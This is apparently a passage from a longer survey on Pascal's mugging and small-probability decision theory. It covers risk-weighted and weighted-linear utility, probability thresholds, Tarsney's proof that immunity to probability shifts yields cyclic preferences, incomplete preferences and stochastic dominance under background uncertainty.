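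In *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks we should distinguish the unlikely from the outlandish. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in return for some pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the mugger's offer but accept the warlord's, even if both had the same tiny chance of success. Snow in Los Angeles fits what we believe about the world, whereas the mugger's interdimensional magic would force us to abandon much of it.

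Kaczmarek's first version of this idea lets an agent ignore possibilities that are too far, on average, from the models of the world it considers possible. In one of his examples, an agent has 49% credence in each of two models and 2% in a third, but the event that only the third model favours is closest on average. The agent may then, absurdly, treat that event as certain. He therefore calls a possibility outlandish only if it requires models in which the agent has hardly any credence.

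That repair again requires ignoring a small probability, this time of a model instead of an outcome. It could also lead us to dismiss a correct new theory, since such a theory may at first have few believers. Nor does a mugger need to claim magical powers. Kaczmarek argues that the mugger will eventually have to promise more than our understanding of the world allows any individual to achieve, but Balfour's mugger got his pint by appealing to published estimates of the future population. Kaczmarek's principle lets a person remain reckless about ordinary long shots without being swayed when a mugger simply tells a bigger lie, but Kaczmarek doesn't claim that it prevents every swindle.

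### Caution about risk

Ignoring small probabilities might also be an extreme form of caution. Expected utility theory represents caution through the utility function, but many critics think that how much someone values an outcome and how they feel about risk are separate matters. The leading alternative is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Lara Buchak developed in 2013 from earlier work by John Quiggin. It adds a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. A prospect's value is the sum, over its possible outcomes x, of

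[r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] × u(x).

If r(p) = p, the bracket is just the probability of x, and the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of 30 Utils, with nothing otherwise, is worth ¼ × 30 = 7.5 Utils, so the agent would rather have 10 Utils for certain, even if its utility is proportional to happy days.

Such an agent is harder to tempt but still reckless. A chance p of a prize worth U is worth r(p) × U, and because r is always rising, r(p) is above zero whenever p is. So the mugger needs a prize worth more than c/r(p). With Pascal's credence of 10^-16 and r(p) = p², he must offer more than 10^32 happy days instead of 10^16. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that only a limit on utility could stop him, as in the ordinary theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees that the theory has serious trouble with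 fanaticism.

This kind of caution makes threats more effective. A chance p of losing L has a value of −L × [1 − r(1 − p)]. When r(p) = p² and p is tiny, this is about −2pL, twice the expected loss. The cautious agent would therefore pay Yudkowsky's mugger even if the threatened harm were only about half of what it would take to make an ordinary expected utility maximiser pay.

Immunity requires a risk function that is flat near zero. Buchak's formal theory excludes such functions, although she mentions, without endorsing, the possibility of ignoring extreme outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a prospect except to break ties, is a limiting case of her theory. If the threshold is ε, the risk function is infinitely close to 0 for probabilities up to ε, infinitely close to 1 for probabilities of at least 1 − ε, and rises in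 a straight line between them. The infinitely small slopes at each end break ties, so the agent still takes a free lottery ticket.

Tail discounting therefore keeps the most important of Buchak's axioms, including dominance and a restricted version of the sure-thing principle. The restricted version applies only when the states of the world, ordered from worst outcome to best, have the same order under both options. In those cases, changing an outcome that both options share can't reverse the agent's preference. These axioms give tail discounting more of a foundation than a bare threshold has, and Beckstead and Thomas think some defences of Buchak's theory carry over to it.

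But her theory allows a wide range of risk functions and gives no reason to choose this one. Tail discounting is also not obviously cautious. A cautious person gives bad outcomes extra weight, but tail discounting gives the very worst outcomes almost none. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, it ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, while the agent with r(p) = p² counts that chance about double. An agent whose risk function was flattened only near zero would ignore unlikely rewards and stay cautious about unlikely disasters, but it could not resist threats.

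Bottomley and Williamson favour a rival account of risk aversion, weighted-linear utility theory, in which caution can increase with the stakes. Each outcome x has a weight w(x) that depends on how good it is, and a prospect's value is

(sum of p(x) × w(x) × u(x)) / (sum of p(x) × w(x)).

Equal weights give ordinary expected utility, and an agent is cautious if better outcomes have lower weights. Suppose any outcome worth up to 100 Utils has a weight of 1, and any better outcome has a weight of 100/u(x). A certain 10^18 Utils is still worth 10^18, because its weight cancels. But a gamble that gives a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth less than 100 × p/(1 − p), however large the prize. At Pascal's odds this is about 10^-14 Utils, so Pascal keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises, even though his utility function is unbounded and he hasn't ignored any probabilities.

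This agent would also rather have 100 Utils for certain than an even chance of any prize. Raising the 100 to a trillion would make the agent more willing to take everyday risks and still leave it unwilling to pay the mugger, but at some point it would have to be timid, as every transitive alternative to recklessness must be. The theory also violates independence, though it keeps the appealing condition that a random choice between two equally good prospects is as good as either. Declining weights avoid recklessness only if they fall at least as fast as utility rises, much as an agent's credences had to fall to protect it from the mugger's offers. Caution about high stakes is a reason to use declining weights, but not obviously a reason to make them decline that fast.

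### Where to draw the line

None of these arguments yields a particular threshold. In *Natural Law decision theory*, Pruss (2017) thinks that rationality requires people to discount tiny chances heavily, because two people who don't can together accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. He also thinks that discounting large chances heavily is plainly irrational. An hour in an uncomfortable chair may not be worth a 1 in 10^1000 chance of any finite amount of bliss, but it is worth a 45% chance of a thousand years of bliss. The right attitude changes somewhere in between, and Pruss tries to explain where by appealing to natural law, the tradition that derives norms from human nature. That might explain why humans should have a threshold, but it doesn't specify the threshold, and it may not apply to other kinds of agent.

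Defenders often reply that the threshold is vague. This answers the objection that a 1.01-in-a-million chance can't matter if a 0.99-in-a-million chance doesn't, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is near one in a million. "Tall" is vague too, yet it is clear why the boundary for adults is nearer two metres than twenty. Nor can vagueness explain why Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's. Buffon at least appeals to what sensible people do, using the example of a 56-year-old who doesn't worry about dying today. But the same man may still buy life insurance, which suggests that he ignores today's risk because there is little he can do about it before tomorrow.

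Monton concedes less than he seems to by letting people set their own thresholds. Expected utility theory doesn't specify how much anyone should prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and a limit on utility is just as hard to locate as a threshold. If a threshold expresses an attitude to risk, it need not be any more objective than a preference between cities.

It makes Monton's stronger claim, that everyone must have a threshold, harder to defend. Baker argues that it seems rationally permissible to value happy days in proportion to their number and to pursue them without special caution about risk. Someone with those attitudes would pay Bostrom's mugger, and Monton needs to explain what mistake they have made. Smith and Kaczmarek claim only that an agent may ignore certain possibilities, which would justify Pascal in refusing but doesn't show that he was wrong to pay.

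Defenders of unbounded utility who call a probability threshold ad hoc face a similar objection. To deal with the St Petersburg game, they have to drop continuity and the countable sure-thing principle, and often their main reason is that these axioms would make utility bounded. That looks much like choosing a threshold because it stops the mugger.

Unbounded utility has a slight advantage over a probability threshold, because a threshold violates independence even in choices between a few modest prizes, while unbounded utility violates none of the four axioms until infinite gambles are included. But an agent with even a slight credence that some ordinary action will lead to a St Petersburg game already faces an infinite gamble, and the finite axioms then no longer determine how the agent should choose.

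## How much immunity can any consistent ranking give?

Most of the rules discussed so far protect an agent only in choices between a sure thing and a long shot, if they protect it at all. Suppose instead that a voter's favourite candidate has a 50% chance of winning an important election, and one more vote would raise that chance by one in 10 million. The voter can go to the polls or spend the hour watching television.

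Giving up an hour of television to vote may seem reasonable even for so small a difference, but an agent with unbounded utility would also sacrifice twenty years of somebody's life for it if enough depended on the election. An agent immune to shifts has some sure improvement that it would never give up for a small enough change in the odds, whatever the stakes. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) proves that an agent can hardly have this immunity without cyclic preferences.

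### Four trades in a circle

Besides immunity to shifts, the proof assumes that every outcome could be better, for instance if somebody lived a little longer. It also assumes that an agent choosing between two certain outcomes prefers the better one.

The proof is shortest with an unrealistically large shift, so suppose the agent regards a shift of one in four as small. There are four equally likely states of the world. The numbers in the table are levels, and each level is better than the one below it by one sure improvement, perhaps twenty years of happy life.

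| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both A and B can be reached from a gamble that gives level 0 in state 1 and level 5 in the other three states. Adding one level in every state gives B. Raising state 1 to level 5 gives A, and this moves a quarter of the probability from a bad outcome to a much better one. An agent immune to shifts of this size prefers the sure improvement, so it prefers B to A.

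The next comparison starts from level 1 in states 1 and 2 and level 6 in states 3 and 4. Raising every state by one level gives C, while raising only state 2, from level 1 to level 6, gives B, so the agent prefers C to B. For the same reason, it prefers D to C and E to D. But A guarantees level 5 and E guarantees only level 4, so the agent also prefers A to E, which makes its preferences circular.

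A smaller shift only makes the circle longer. For a shift of one in 10 million, the proof uses 10 million states and 10 million trades. Tarsney points out that if an agent ignores only differences below 10^-15, it may have no circle shorter than 10^15 steps. Exploiting it at one trade per second would take more than 30 million years. He accepts that this makes the result less troubling but still thinks circular preferences are a very serious drawback.

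The proof doesn't use utilities, independence or even full transitivity, and the levels don't have to measure amounts of value. It resembles an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit against the view that a large benefit to one person always outweighs tiny benefits to any number of people. A defender of that view can reply that some small benefits never add up to a large one, so that no number of licks of a lollipop equals a close friendship. The corresponding reply fails here because enough probability shifts of one in 10 million add up to certainty.

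One could deny that every outcome can be improved, as might somebody who thinks that only suffering matters and that an empty world is therefore the best possible. But most people who object to paying the mugger don't believe this, and a parallel proof about losses requires only that every outcome could be worse.

If an agent's preferences are transitive and it can compare any two prospects, it must prefer refusing at least one of the four trades to accepting it. So for any sure improvement and any size of shift, however tiny, there is some situation in which the agent prefers a shift of that size or smaller to the improvement. This applies even to agents that would never pay Bostrom's mugger.

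### What the standard remedies leave exposed

Bounded utility is one example, provided utility keeps rising towards its limit without reaching it. The earlier agent's utility levels off towards a limit of a million Utils, and the first life is worth about one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will soon die out, and that otherwise 100 trillion good lives will follow. The agent can either remove the risk or add 1,000 good lives whatever happens. Removing the risk adds only 100 lives on average, so an agent that simply counted lives would add the 1,000.

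The bounded agent removes the risk. If 100 trillion lives are coming anyway, 1,000 more add almost nothing to its utility. They matter only in the one-in-a-trillion case where humanity dies out. In that case they add about 1,000 Utils, while preventing extinction would add almost a million. The limit on utility therefore makes this agent give up 1,000 lives to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, which is the kind of choice the limit was supposed to prevent.

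Tail discounting, as an earlier example showed, doesn't protect against shifts either, because it ignores only the best and worst extremes of a prospect.

Tarsney describes a rule that does provide immunity, called quantile discounting. It orders each prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, giving each one space in proportion to its probability, and then compares the two prospects at each point, median with median, 90th percentile with 90th percentile, and so on. If one prospect is worse at only a tiny share of the points and better at a large enough share, the agent prefers it, however big the differences are. In the election, staying at home is better by an hour of television at almost every point. Voting is better only over one ten-millionth of the range, somewhere in the middle, so the agent ignores that part and stays at home.

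An agent that ignores differences over a quarter of the line has circular preferences over the options in the table. Each option from B to E is better than the one before it in three places out of four, so the agent makes all four trades. It ends up with E, which is worse than A everywhere.

The other way to get immunity is a utility function that reaches its maximum. Suppose utility rises until there are a trillion long, happy lives and then stays flat. The circle can't form, because past that point further improvements add no utility. But the agent is indifferent between one trillion happy lives and two trillion, even when it can have either for certain. Tarsney finds this implausible. He also thinks it is backwards to deny that saving a life always makes the world better just to make things easier for decision theorists.

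This immunity is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only improvements large enough to raise every outcome, including extinction, to the maximum. In the extinction example, an extra 1,000 lives would still rank below a one-in-a-trillion shift in probability, since they would add no value if 100 trillion lives were coming anyway.

### Ranking less

An agent with no preference at all about some of the trades could avoid the circle without positively preferring any of the tiny shifts. Tarsney develops this idea as "constrained permissivism" in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. This view allows a rational agent to have bounded utility or to leave some prospects unranked, but not to be reckless or immune to shifts.

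A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they seem to let an agent trade its way to a worse option. Suppose an agent has 1,000 happy days for certain, and has no preference between those and a long shot at a vast number of days. It also has no preference between the long shot and 999 days for certain, because one day is too little to settle such a hard comparison. (If it had been indifferent between 1,000 days and the long shot, it would have preferred the long shot to 999 days.) The agent might then swap the 1,000 days for the long shot, and the long shot for 999 days. Its preferences don't require these swaps, but they don't seem to rule them out.

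Tarsney answers by treating a preference as a kind of intention. To prefer one prospect to another is to intend not to choose the second in any final choice where the first is available. Two rules limit which intentions a rational agent may have.

- **Dominated actions:** The agent must not intend to take an action if some other available plan stochastically dominates every plan that includes it.
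- **Dominated strategies:** The agent's intentions, taken together, must not commit it to a prospect that another available prospect stochastically dominates.

Under the first rule, the agent may swap its 1,000 days for the long shot only if it intends not to swap the long shot for 999 days later. Once it has made the first swap, it therefore prefers the long shot to 999 days, although it had no preference between them before.

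In the case of the blue and green coins, the first rule forbids the agent to take the plain blue ticket, because taking the double one and keeping it dominates taking the plain one. The second rule forbids it to take the double ticket while intending to exchange it for the green one whatever the blue coin shows, so it must leave open keeping the double ticket for at least some results. An agent that maximised expected value would always intend to make the exchange, because the green ticket has infinite expected value. On this view, maximising expected value without limit is therefore irrational.

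An agent with incomplete preferences can still come very close to ranking all gambles by expected value. It may intend to choose whatever has the higher expected value until it meets a gamble like the St Petersburg game, and it can rank any finite list of finite gambles exactly as expected value does. So it may hand its wallet to Bostrom's mugger, and there is no particular finite offer that it must refuse. An agent with bounded utility can do much the same if its bound is high enough, but its utility function fixes in advance where it will stop following expected value, which an agent with incomplete preferences can leave undecided.

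A consistent ranking can't go as far in the opposite direction, because a finite list of prospects is enough to give an agent that is immune to shifts cyclic preferences. An agent with a consistent ranking can still behave like an immune one for a while. Suppose it faces the four trades in order and begins with only one preference, for A over E. If it trades A for B, B for C and C for D, each choice commits it to ranking the new prospect at least as high as the old one. By the time it holds D, it ranks D at least as high as A, and therefore above E, so it refuses to trade D for E, even though that trade is the same kind as the three it accepted.

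This proposal gives up completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can still believe that value has no upper limit, but no single utility function represents its preferences, because any such function would rank every pair of finite gambles. Giving up completeness also lets the agent avoid recklessness without becoming timid. If it had to rank every pair and could not be reckless, it would have to prefer some sure good to a tiny chance of any prize, however large. With incomplete preferences, it may have no preference between them. Such an agent can refuse the mugger without being irrational, but it can't say that refusing is better, and another agent with the same gaps in its preferences could pay.

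Tarsney calls this part of his work speculative, and he has not proved his conjecture that the first rule protects incomplete preferences from every money pump. The rules also don't stop an agent from losing money by changing its intentions between choices. The case against recklessness depends on a game with infinitely many prizes, so someone who thinks a rational agent may make dominated choices in such games doesn't need to leave anything unranked.

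*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) raises a further challenge by arguing against the idea that some outcomes are incomparable in value. The argument relies on two principles about lotteries. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

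An example shows how these principles can conflict. Suppose that, for each of two sisters, neither a career in music nor one in medicine would be better than the other, even if one paid slightly more. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides whether both become musicians or both become doctors. In the second, it decides which sister becomes the musician and which the doctor, and both earn slightly more. Each sister has an even chance of either career in both lotteries but earns more in the second, so the second should be better. Yet compared with both being musicians, either outcome of the second lottery makes one sister a slightly better-paid musician and the other a doctor, which is neither better nor worse for her. The same is true of the comparison with both being doctors, so no outcome of the second lottery seems better than any outcome of the first.

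This argument weakens one familiar reason for expecting gaps in a ranking, which is that some goods seem too different to compare. It doesn't refute constrained permissivism, which assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes and leaves gaps only between gambles.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Permissivism might seem too permissive because, without further constraints, it lets an agent refuse a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives in favour of a 51% chance of saving ten, since neither option stochastically dominates the other. Tarsney (2019) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that dominance becomes much more demanding if the agent cares about the total value of the world and is unsure how much value there is in the parts it can't affect.

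His simplest example compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save somebody and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death. Suppose the total value of the world is measured in lives, and x is any level of that total. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts the total to at least x whenever the rest of the world is below x by no more than two lives. If it fails, it drops the total below x whenever the rest of the world is at x or less than one life above it. Since success and failure are equally likely, the gamble makes reaching x more likely if the rest of the world is more likely to be in the two-life range below x than in the one-life range above it.

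The range below x is twice as wide. If the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the wider range always contains more probability. The gamble then raises the chance of reaching every level, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing. Wilkinson's repaired argument about ancient Egypt relies on the same effect.

Very modest uncertainty can bring the requirements of stochastic dominance close to those of expected value. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of its best guess, and its uncertainty has exponential tails. Suppose also that the gamble still has a 50% chance of causing a death, but now saves two lives with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The gamble has positive expected value when p is above 25%, and stochastic dominance requires taking it once p is above about 25.2%.

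The result requires tails that are exponential or heavier, so that extreme totals don't become improbable too quickly. With a normal distribution, the density far out in the lower tail rises so steeply that the one-life range above x contains more probability than the two-life range below it, so the gamble no longer dominates. The argument also assumes that total value is the value of what the agent does plus the value of the rest of the world, and that the value of the rest of the world is independent of the agent's choice and its results.

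Tiny probabilities behave differently. A long shot with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than p, however large its prize. A small sure gain raises the chance of reaching the likeliest levels by roughly the size of the gain divided by the spread of the agent's uncertainty. So if p is too small, the long shot can't dominate. For a very large prize and suitably heavy tails, Tarsney gives the approximate threshold as

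p = sure gain / interquartile range of the background value.

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If that range is 10 trillion lives and the sure gain is one life, the threshold probability is one in 10 trillion. An agent that respects stochastic dominance must take a long shot whose probability is clearly above the threshold if the prize is large enough. Below the threshold, dominance doesn't require the agent to take the long shot, however large the prize.

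For Bostrom's Pascal, the sure gain is one happy day and the probability is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The table uses 20,000 days per life, as Balfour's mugger does.

| Interquartile range of background value | Approximate threshold for giving up one day | Does dominance require Pascal to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 days, if he cares only about his own life | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| 10 billion lives | 1 in 2 × 10^14 | No |
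| 10 trillion lives | 1 in 2 × 10^17 | Yes |

Tarsney thinks uncertainty about past human and animal lives on Earth alone amounts to at least billions of lives. If Pascal cares about everyone impartially and is uncertain enough about the rest of the world, he may have to pay the mugger. This would hold even with bounded utility or tail discounting, as long as his preferences respect stochastic dominance.

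The same calculation applies to charity. A donor could spend $3,500 either to save about one life or to reduce the risk of human extinction. Tarsney considers two estimates, which imply that spending the money on extinction risk has about a 1.4 in 10^15 or a 3.5 in 10^12 chance of securing an astronomically valuable future. Only the higher chance exceeds a threshold of one in 10 trillion. Tarsney suspects that a careful analysis would favour reducing the risk, but doesn't think dominance supports every sacrifice that expected value might demand. For example, it probably doesn't require people to wear full protective equipment to work in case they are carrying an undetected pathogen that could end humanity.

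In the 2019 paper, Tarsney went further and proposed that an option is rational whenever no other available option stochastically dominates it. The blog post *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to conclude that neither of two options is better just because neither dominates the other, and proposes using dominance only as a backup where expected values fail. This objection has less force against the later permissivist view, because that view uses dominance to limit preferences and lets agents rank options more fully if they wish.

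This use of dominance is also open to Wilkinson's earlier objection to choices that depend on distant events nobody can affect. When Pascal's uncertainty about the value in the rest of the world is 10 trillion lives, dominance requires him to pay. If he learned the exact amount, dominance would permit him to refuse, whatever the amount was. Tarsney's second rule partly answers this objection. If Pascal expects to learn the amount before choosing, he can't plan to refuse regardless of what he learns, because that plan has the same dominated prospect as refusing now. But if he already knows the amount, he may refuse, so his ignorance of distant history still affects what he must do.

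A commenter on *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems*, a forum post about Tarsney's theory, asked whether the theory would require paying $5 to someone who threatened to torture a googol people, and then paying again as the price rose. The reply was that this depends on particular assumptions about the background uncertainty. Unlike expected value, Tarsney's threshold does at least limit how much one can be required to give up. With a credence of 10^-16 and an interquartile range of 10 trillion lives, dominance could require Pascal to give up at most about 20 happy days, however large the promised reward.
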